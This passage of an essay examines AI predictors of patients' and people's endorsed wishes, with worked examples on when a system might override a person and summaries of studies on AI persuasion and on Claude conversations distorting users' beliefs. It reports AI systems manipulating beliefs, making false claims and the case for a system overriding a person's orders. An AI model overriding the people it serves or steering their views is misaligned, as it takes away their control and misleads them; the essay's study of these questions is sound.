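A patient's earlier answers can also go out of date. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of end-of-life preferences were stable over time, even among patients with advance directives (written instructions for future treatment). If that figure applied to S, a tool that perfectly reproduced her answers from two years ago would match what she would say today only about 70% of the time.

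Researchers who score digital twins treat this kind of inconsistency largely as noise and adjust for it, but in medicine it may be the most important thing to get right. One doctor in the survey by Benzinger and colleagues pointed out that many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment. A man might say at 50 that he would rather die than be paralysed, then at 60 be paralysed and glad to be alive. If he then falls unconscious, a predictor trained on healthy people's answers will reproduce his view at 50. Under substituted judgment, the decision should be the one he would make in his present circumstances, which favours his view at 60.

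His case is easy because he lived long enough to change his mind. If the accident that paralysed him had also left him unconscious, his family would have only his earlier statement to go on. They might suspect that he would have adapted, as many people do, but to act on that suspicion they would have to go against what he had said.

Preferences depend on the situation as well as on time. Someone might accept a ventilator for a week after a brain injury but not for the rest of her life. *Patient preference predictors revisited* uses intensive care for brain injuries to argue that predictors must account for setting, timing and relationships to be of any use to doctors.

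### What the tool learns to predict

A group of ethicists, doctors and computer scientists ran into a basic question when they began designing a resuscitation predictor. As one account on a BMJ blog puts it, should they train it to predict the "code status" a patient had, or the one the patient would have wanted? (Code status is the instruction in a hospital record about whether to attempt resuscitation.)

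Hospital records are convenient, but they show what staff wrote down, which may differ from what the patient wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which recorded orders agreed with patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. A predictor trained on those orders could predict them very accurately and still be wrong about most patients' wishes. Past treatment choices reflect the patient more directly, but knowing that someone always accepted antibiotics does not tell us whether she would accept a feeding tube.

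Survey answers at least come from the people themselves, though they may rest on false beliefs. In the Swiss survey, only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to survive CPR outside hospital and go home, and those who did were less likely to want CPR. If a man says he wants CPR because he thinks half of such patients survive, a model could correctly predict his survey answer and still be wrong about what he would choose once a doctor had told him the real figure.

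Asking what a patient *would choose* leaves open how much she knows when she chooses and what state of mind she is in. In one influential formulation, which Howard and colleagues quote, the patient "miraculously" wakes for a few moments. Suppose a woman has always valued her independence and has said that a long decline in a nursing home would be her worst nightmare. But she also panics in hospitals and agrees to whatever a doctor suggests. If she woke for a few moments and a doctor suggested a feeding tube, she would probably agree to it.

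In 2015, John Phillips and David Wendler proposed a different reading, the *endorsed life* approach, in which a surrogate should choose the treatment that best fits the life the patient valued and wanted to lead. For this woman, that probably means no tube. The two readings therefore give a predictor different targets. The target in the endorsed life approach comes closer to her endorsed wish, and even a perfect forecast of what she would say on waking would be the wrong answer.

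Relatives already reason in something like this way. According to *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, a review of research on patients like S, families with no statement from the patient consider the patient's life history and personality, and families who have one sometimes set it aside because they think it doesn't apply. The endorsed life approach makes sense of this practice, but it makes a predictor harder to check. Researchers can compare a forecast with a survey answer, but to check whether a treatment fits someone's life, they first have to decide what that life was about, and S's husband and parents may disagree about that.

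### Other people's statistics and the patient's own reasons

In 2018 the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared population predictors to a problem in law. A bus knocks someone down in a town where the Blue company runs 80% of the buses, and there is no other evidence about whose bus it was. Many people think a court should not hold the Blue company liable on this basis, even though it is probably responsible. Sharadin argued that anyone who distrusts bare statistics in court should also distrust them when deciding a patient's treatment. His argument doesn't apply to someone who would let the court rely on the 80%. The cases also differ in that a court can dismiss a claim when the evidence is too weak, while a patient's doctors have to do something.

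Earp and colleagues describe a strong version of Stephen John's objection, in which people who decide for a patient should consider only the reasons, values and evidence that she took into account, or would have. A population predictor uses facts such as S's age, 26, and the region she comes from, but she would not refuse the tube for those reasons. She might refuse it because she dreads being helpless.

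Emily Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler reviewed these criticisms in 2022 and concluded that they give no reason to reject a predictor. Their case is stronger if we distinguish S's reasons for refusing from other people's reasons for believing that she would refuse. Her husband may believe it because she always went quiet when they drove past the nursing home. Her silence would not be her reason for refusing, but it would be odd to tell him to ignore it.

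John's objection still has some force, because a family that knows a patient's reasons can tell when a prediction no longer applies. If S would refuse the tube only because she thought recovery was impossible, a promising new scan should make them reconsider. If she would refuse it because she thinks tube feeding is undignified, the scan may not matter. A bare prediction of "refuse, 80%" looks the same in both cases. Training a model on her emails wouldn't necessarily help, since it might pick up on a turn of phrase that is common among people who refuse treatment, which is information about S but not her reason for refusing.

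Another objection is that even a correct guess is not a choice the patient made. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". If S had signed a refusal of tube feeding last month, and a predictor gave a 95% chance that she would want it, her doctors should normally follow the refusal. She had settled the matter, and they would not need to work out whether her signature was better evidence than the model. Funer and Hempeler accordingly rank the grounds for a decision:

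1. what the patient actually said or wrote about her treatment,
2. what she would presumably want, given her values and earlier choices,
3. what would be in her best interests.

A predictor belongs at the second level, and Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences. But a husband's guess belongs there too, so the objection shows why a directive should override a prediction, not why a relative's opinion should. A good prediction could help S's treatment fit her values even though she can no longer have the final say. Funer and Hempeler conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into building predictors, so that fewer families have to guess.

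Patients may also care who does the guessing. S might want her husband to decide even if a predictor were more accurate, because she trusts him or because he will have to live with the result. Howard and colleagues report that most patients want their loved ones to make these decisions, but those patients could also want their loved ones to have help. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% supported using a predictor if they were incapacitated in a car accident and 15.2% opposed it.

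Surrogates see it slightly differently. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made such decisions, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. But a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision, whatever method the patient would have preferred. If S would have wanted her family to follow the predictor and her husband refuses to look at it, predicting her treatment preference more accurately won't resolve the disagreement.

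### When the patient can answer back

Defenders of predictors often argue that surrogates have a biased view of what patients want. In *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023), Segers points out that if bias is a reason to set aside what a husband says about his wife's wishes, a predictor might one day be a reason to set aside what a competent patient says about her own. Most of the Swiss respondents, after all, misjudged the treatment they were being asked about. Segers doesn't advocate overruling competent patients, but thinks the case for predictors reopens the question of whether to do so.

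Suppose a 75-year-old woman refuses a heart operation, and a predictor with a good record gives a 90% chance that she would accept it. If she were unconscious, that forecast might be the best guide her doctors had. Since she is awake, they can ask her why she refused. Perhaps she has confused the operation with a riskier one her brother had, and will agree once someone explains, in which case the forecast was useful because it prompted them to ask. If she understands the operation and still says no, her doctors know the choice that the predictor was built to estimate.

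Doctors already deal with the worry that a patient is refusing an operation out of fear by assessing whether she can understand and weigh the decision. If she can, she may refuse, even unwisely, whatever the predictor's record. This holds even if the prediction reflects something deeper than her refusal, and she would accept the operation if she were less frightened.

Patients who are able to answer can also be influenced. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025), 15 people aged 40 and over trained an AI agent, built on GPT-4o, to make resuscitation decisions for them. In each of five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, they made their own choice before seeing the agent's, and their feedback shaped its later suggestions. The agent's choices matched theirs 86.7% of the time.

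That is much higher than the scores for surrogates, but Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warned against treating it as a measure of success. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, he says high agreement could also mean that people were going along with the machine, or that the model was simply agreeable. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then adopted its view. If the 86.7% includes those cases, the agent matched people's first choices only about 75% of the time.

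Some of those participants may have heard a good argument and changed their minds for the better. One said the agent had given her words for what she was feeling. Choo worries that someone who borrows an agent's words may also take on a position she didn't hold before. Asking her again some weeks later, without the agent, would better show whether she stood by it.

The same risk arises when a predictor drafts an advance directive for a person to correct and approve while she still can, which is one of its more promising uses. If she reads the draft carefully and corrects any mistakes, the directive will reflect her own decisions. But if she signs it without much thought, her doctors may one day follow the model's guess, believing it was her decision.

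## What accuracy deference to an AI would need

Someone who signs an advance directive drafted by a model, without thinking much about it, has deferred to the model about how she might die. Whether that was sensible depends partly on the model's accuracy, but two invented examples show that a single accuracy score doesn't settle the question. Both assume there is a fact about which wants the person would stand by on reflection, whichever account of reflection one prefers.

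### Forecasting a person's lapses

Nadia decides every evening whether to practise the cello or watch television. On 80 evenings out of 100 she does what she would stand by, which is sometimes practising and sometimes watching television. On the other 20 she does the opposite, perhaps because she is tired. A system forecasts what she will do and is right at the same rate, *a*, on both kinds of evening.

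When she does what she would stand by, a correct forecast also identifies her endorsed wish. When she lapses, a correct forecast gets her wish wrong, and only a mistaken forecast gets it right. The forecasts therefore match her endorsed wishes at this rate:

0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.2 + 0.6*a*

| Right about her choices (*a*) | Matches her wishes overall | Matches on the 80 evenings | Matches on the 20 evenings |
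|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

Better forecasts bring the system closer to Nadia's wishes on average, because she endorses most of her choices. But on the 20 evenings when she chooses something she doesn't want, as forecasts improve from coin-toss accuracy to perfect, the system goes from matching her wishes half the time to never matching them. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore only match the 80 evenings out of 100 that she spends as she wishes without it. If she let the 90% forecaster choose for her, that number would fall to 74.

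The 80% limit applies to a system that is equally accurate on both kinds of evening. A system that is worse at forecasting lapses can exceed it. Suppose a system correctly forecasts 95% of her choices on ordinary evenings and 60% of her lapses. It then forecasts 88 of her 100 choices correctly and matches her wishes on 84 evenings. A system that always reported her wishes correctly would be right about her choices on only 80 evenings. A company that ranked systems by their accuracy on held-out choices would place the 90% forecaster above both.

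### When the person and the system disagree

Suppose Nadia has a different system, whose developers have somehow got it to predict people's endorsed wishes. It is right about hers 90% of the time, while her own on-the-spot judgement is right 85% of the time. Its higher accuracy may seem reason enough for her to defer to it.

Deferring to the AI changes the choice only when the AI and the person disagree. Because there are only two options, either the AI or the person is right in each of those cases, but not both. How often the AI is right in them depends on how often the two disagree.

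| Out of 100 decisions | If they disagree on 15 | If they disagree on 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 75 |
| Only the system right | 10 | 15 |
| Only Nadia right | 5 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 |
| System right when they disagree | 10 of 15 (67%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

If the system's accuracy exceeds hers by *g* and they disagree on a share *d* of decisions, the system is right in 1/2 + *g*/(2*d*) of the disagreements. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 22% of decisions, and the system would be right in about 61% of those. A system that scores 90% could therefore be wrong in about four of every ten cases where it contradicts her.

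Whether 60% or 67% is good enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the system can act for Nadia, and has to either override her or comply. If it overrides her and she was right, the cost is *O*. If it complies and she was wrong, the cost is *C*. With a probability *q* that the system is right, overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*O* and complying has an expected cost of *qC*. Overriding is cheaper if

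*q* > *O* / (*O* + *C*)

When wrongly overriding a person is as bad as wrongly obeying them, the system needs to be just over 50% sure that they would want to be overridden. If Nadia writes a furious email to her sister at midnight, wrongly sending it might be nine times as bad as wrongly holding it until morning, so the system should hold it if there is more than a 10% chance that she would want that. If she tells the system not to sell her cello, wrongly selling it might be nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it, so the system would need to be more than 90% sure that she would want it sold before it overrode her.

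Being overruled may also be bad for her even when the system is right. Suppose each mistake does her 10 units of harm, and being overruled does her 4 units whoever was right. The accuracy the system needs then rises from 50% to 70%, because (10 + 4)/20 is 0.7, and the system no longer reaches it in either column of the table. Someone who thinks the decision is hers by right would object to assigning any number to the harm of being overruled.

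A system that only advises Nadia doesn't overrule her, because she decides whether to follow the advice, so she can reasonably ask for less accuracy from it than from a system that acts for her. People seem to make a similar distinction. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) asked 121 people in the US and UK which of three AI advisers they would use for tasks such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. On the same six tasks, people would not consult any of the advisers in 12% of cases and would not let any of them act in 38%.

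### When inferring beats obeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a model in which a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and each time the robot either complies or overrides her by doing something else. The person knows what she wants and the robot doesn't, but it can learn from her orders. She is noisily rational, so she is more likely to order better actions but sometimes orders a worse one.

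The paper proves that a robot that acts on the best possible estimate of what a person wants does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys her. The first robot can still follow her orders, and it departs from one only when its estimate favors another action. It has something to gain if she ever gives a bad order. In the long run it gains most with people whose orders are least reliable, although it learns from them more slowly because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

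This guarantee assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose Nadia's coffee machine has a button for decaf and a button for regular, and over 50 mornings she presses decaf 45 times and regular 5 times. If the five presses of regular were slips, a machine that obeys the buttons makes the wrong coffee one morning in ten, while a machine that has learned she prefers decaf, and makes it whatever she presses, is never wrong.

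But perhaps she pressed regular on those five mornings because she had slept badly. A machine whose model leaves out sleep will still treat the presses as slips and serve her decaf when she most wants caffeine, whereas the obedient machine would have been right every time. The record of her 50 orders is the same whether she slipped or wanted regular.

Milli and colleagues found this reversal in simulations. When the robot's model left out features of the options that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient than the correct model would have, but the robot still eventually gained as much as it could from acting on its own estimate. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

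It also proposes a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether acting on them would have led to the same action. If they often wouldn't have, the person is probably ordering things that the model can't explain, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots with this check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The check wouldn't help with the coffee machine, because a simple liking for regular coffee explains each individual press of the regular button.

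The model also assumes that the person's mistakes are random. Martin, the smoker who resolved to quit, doesn't buy cigarettes through occasional random slips. A robot that treated his twenty years of purchases as orders with random errors would become very confident that he wants to smoke. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't truly fit this assumption. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make sure robots err towards obedience.

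### What Nadia would need to know about the system

Before she deferred to a system about what she wants, Nadia would need good reason to believe that

- it predicts her endorsed wishes, rather than her choices or her answers to questions,
- it is right often enough when she disagrees with it, given what is at stake,
- it reports accurately how likely it is to be right in the case at hand,
- it stays accurate in situations unlike those it learned from, and
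- she would have endorsed the wishes it attributes to her without its influence.

Accurate reports of confidence would let Nadia defer only when it helps. The system is right in 10 of the 15 disagreements. Suppose it reports near certainty in six of them and is right in all six, and reports roughly even odds in the other nine and is right in four. If Nadia defers on the six and keeps her own view on the nine, she will be right in 91 decisions out of 100, compared with 85 if she decides alone and 90 if she always defers. Without those reports, she would have to treat all 15 disagreements alike.

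Unfamiliar situations are a problem because the decisions people most want help with are usually rare. Suppose researchers test a system on 1,000 of someone's decisions, of which 990 are everyday ones, such as what to eat or watch, and 10 are major ones, such as whether to take a job or marry. If the system gets 900 of the everyday decisions right and all 10 of the major ones wrong, it still scores 90%. Someone who wanted to rely on it for a job offer would need a separate score for major decisions, but one person makes too few of them to calculate that score with any precision. Researchers could pool many people's major decisions, but the pooled score would be less informative about any one person.

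A system that knew a person's reasons might do better in new situations, as the professor's second job offer suggested. Tests that check only the final answer don't reveal whether a system knows those reasons. In the study by Park and colleagues, the three advisors differed in whether their reasons matched the participant's. The researchers prepared four replies to each of eight dilemmas, then used a questionnaire about each participant's values to choose three replies and assign them to the advisors. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For a participant who cared more about kindness than achievement, one advisor recommended the party because going would show that she cared. Another recommended it because being there would strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying at home because looking after a friendship also means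 not overextending oneself.

A test that compared only recommendations would give the first two advisors the same score, even though their reasons could lead them to different answers if, for example, nobody else she knew was going to the party. When participants chose whom to ask for advice, 40% of their choices went to the advisor who shared their reasons but made the opposite recommendation, 31% to the one who matched on both, and 29% to the one who matched only on the decision. The researchers suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they care about. The study didn't test whether the advice led to better decisions, and it inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire without checking what the participant would actually have done.

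### Endorsement that the system produced

An assistant might predict that Nadia would want to give up the cello if she thought about it, and then spend fifteen minutes explaining to her why. If she agrees, the prediction has come true, but the assistant may have known nothing about her beforehand.

Current AI systems are persuasive enough for this to matter. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The AI systems moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000.

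Among people who had opposed the proposal they were asked to discuss, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system. A prediction that each of these opponents would support the proposal on reflection would have been wrong about all of them before the conversation and right about nearly half of them afterwards, even though the predictor had no new information about them.

Some of those people may have changed their minds for good reasons, since the AI systems mostly gave them information. But the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. No one who defines an endorsed wish in terms of reflection means reflection based on false claims.

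When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, an AI system got people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. So asking people again after a long gap would remove much of the effect of a single conversation. It wouldn't remove the influence of an assistant that someone talks to every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people converse with AI. The experiments were also about policies and charity, and people may be easier or harder to persuade on questions about their own lives.

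*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence about people's own lives from an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work for Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They regard deference as harmful only when it has one of these effects. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They used a Claude model to classify the conversations, after checking its ratings against human ones.

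The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sometimes the harm was visible in the conversation. In about 18 conversations per 100,000, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 48 per 100,000, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of them. Most of these users expressed no regret, because they still held those beliefs. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never go back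 and say so.

Users' ratings were not a reliable sign of the problem. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a thumbs-up less often than average. A system trained to predict approval from these ratings would learn to avoid some of the messages people regret, but it would not learn to avoid misleading people who never find out.

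### Testing whether someone endorses a wish

There is no answer key for endorsed wishes, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests. Four seem most promising.

| Test | Question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later endorsement | Does she stand by it months afterwards? | She may have got used to a choice she would not have wanted |
| Regret | Is she sorry that she went along with it? | She may never discover that it misled her |
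| Advance commitment | Would she bind herself to it beforehand? | She may not foresee the situation, or may change for good reason |
| Structured deliberation | What does she conclude after hearing the facts and the arguments on each side? | Whoever picked the facts and arguments may have shaped her answer |

Counting regrets can make a system look far more accurate than it is. Suppose a system wrongly overrides people in 10 cases out of 100, and the people affected notice only three of those errors. Its error rate would appear to be 3% instead of 10%. Counting regrets can also make a system look worse than it is, because people regret sensible decisions that turned out badly. Someone who took a good job at a company that then went bankrupt may wish she hadn't, though she would make the same choice again with the same information.

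Asking people later whether they endorse a choice can reveal some mistakes they were slow to notice, but their answers usually cover only the option they ended up with. The professor might come to endorse either job, so a survey ten years later could record a success whichever one a system had chosen for him.

Commitments, like the limits people set on their phone use, are better evidence than survey answers because the person gives something up to make them. But people rarely make commitments about decisions like whether to take a job in another city, and someone who doesn't want to commit may just prefer to keep her options open. A commitment also reflects what the person wanted when she made it, and she may have changed since, like the man who had once said he would rather die than be paralysed.

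Structured deliberation comes closest to meeting the definition because it gives people information and time. But it is slow, and it might create the wish it is supposed to uncover. Researchers could check for this by taking the same person, or similar people, through the question with different facilitators and arguments. If the conclusions depended heavily on who ran the session, they would reflect the sessions more than what the participants want.

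Researchers could measure a system's influence on the wishes it predicts by having it record its predictions before it talks to anyone, then showing them to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Everyone would go through the same deliberation and answer again some months later. Suppose the predictions matched the wishes of 70% of the people who never saw them and 85% of those who did. The 70% would be the better estimate of how accurately the system had predicted people's wishes. Seeing the predictions would account for the other 15 points, though some participants may have recognised something true about themselves that they wouldn't have reached alone. Researchers would also need to compare the 70% with the accuracy of predicting the most common wish for everyone. If that were 68%, the system would have added very little.

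### What two recent methods measured

Some researchers now build systems to infer why people behave as they do. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the inversion problem and describes one such system. The software takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days, and language models turn these into short descriptions of what she did. A model then groups descriptions that seem to share a motive or to conflict, and writes an "insight" explaining each group. It repeats this with each day's insights to find patterns across days. One description can support several insights. For instance, a morning of administrative work might suggest that someone takes on too much or, next to a list of unfinished urgent tasks, that she is putting off harder work.

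To test the insights, the researchers asked nine people to rate statements about themselves from −3 to 3. Some of the statements were insights, and the rest came from an existing system that mainly records facts and preferences. Participants thought the insights revealed much more about who they were (1.17 on average, against −0.37 for the other statements). They rated the insights slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), but that difference could be chance.

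Twelve other people then rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave actions based on insights 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. The two kinds of action were equally useful in the short term.

All of these ratings are self-reports. They show that people recognised themselves in the insights and liked the proposals, which is encouraging, but the study had no follow-up months later to check whether they stood by the needs the system attributed to them. It would also have helped to show participants some insights about a stranger, to see how much of the recognition was specific to them. Ahn and colleagues ran a similar check by reassigning digital twins to the wrong people.

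Some reactions suggest that the insights changed how people saw themselves. One participant said reading them was like looking in a mirror and finally understanding. Another read that his cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and wondered whether he had a problem. He decided the tension was real but not a bad thing. Zhao and colleagues count this as an error, because the system was wrong about what was good for him. He caught it because he stopped to think, and someone who trusted the system more might have cooked less. Another participant found several insights skewed because the software had observed her only during spring break.

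*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the other method, welfare-aware preference acquisition. It is meant for developers who want a language model to suit many different people. They need to know which of two responses each person prefers, and asking everyone is expensive. An AI system can guess most of the answers, but it guesses some people's preferences much less accurately than others', so the method decides which questions to put to real people. Despite the word "welfare" in its name, it doesn't measure how well people's lives go.

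The method gives each person a "utility", which is 1 minus the average squared error in the preferences assigned to her in the training data. Suppose that, for each of four pairs of responses, the AI system predicts a 70% chance that she prefers the first, and she does in three of them. The squared errors are 0.09 for each of those three and 0.49 for the fourth, so her utility is 0.81. If the developers ask her about the fourth pair, its error falls to zero and her utility rises to about 0.93. The method repeatedly picks the question expected to add the most to a weighted total of everyone's utilities. Developers can give extra weight to people the system currently represents badly, or to a group that matters for a particular application.

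In tests on four collections of invented people, the method used real labels for 20% of the comparisons and raised average utility from about 82% to about 90%. Picking questions at random raised it to about 85%. Language models trained on the resulting data also predicted preferences better, closing 75% to 86% of the gap between models trained only on AI guesses and models trained on the true labels.

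The "true labels" in those tests were the synthetic preferences of written personas. Other tests used answers to opinion surveys. Thirteen human raters also judged how well the trained models' responses suited particular personas, but those personas weren't real people. Ding and colleagues say that future evaluations should include judgements from the people being represented.

The method's use of squared error would be useful for deference because it rewards a system for reporting its actual confidence. If someone prefers the first response 70% of the time, a system that reports 70% has an expected error of 0.21, while one that reports 100% has an expected error of 0.30. But that confidence is about which response the person will pick. If she always picks the more flattering of two responses and wishes she didn't, a system that predicts her choices correctly would still assign the flattering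 response a utility of 1.
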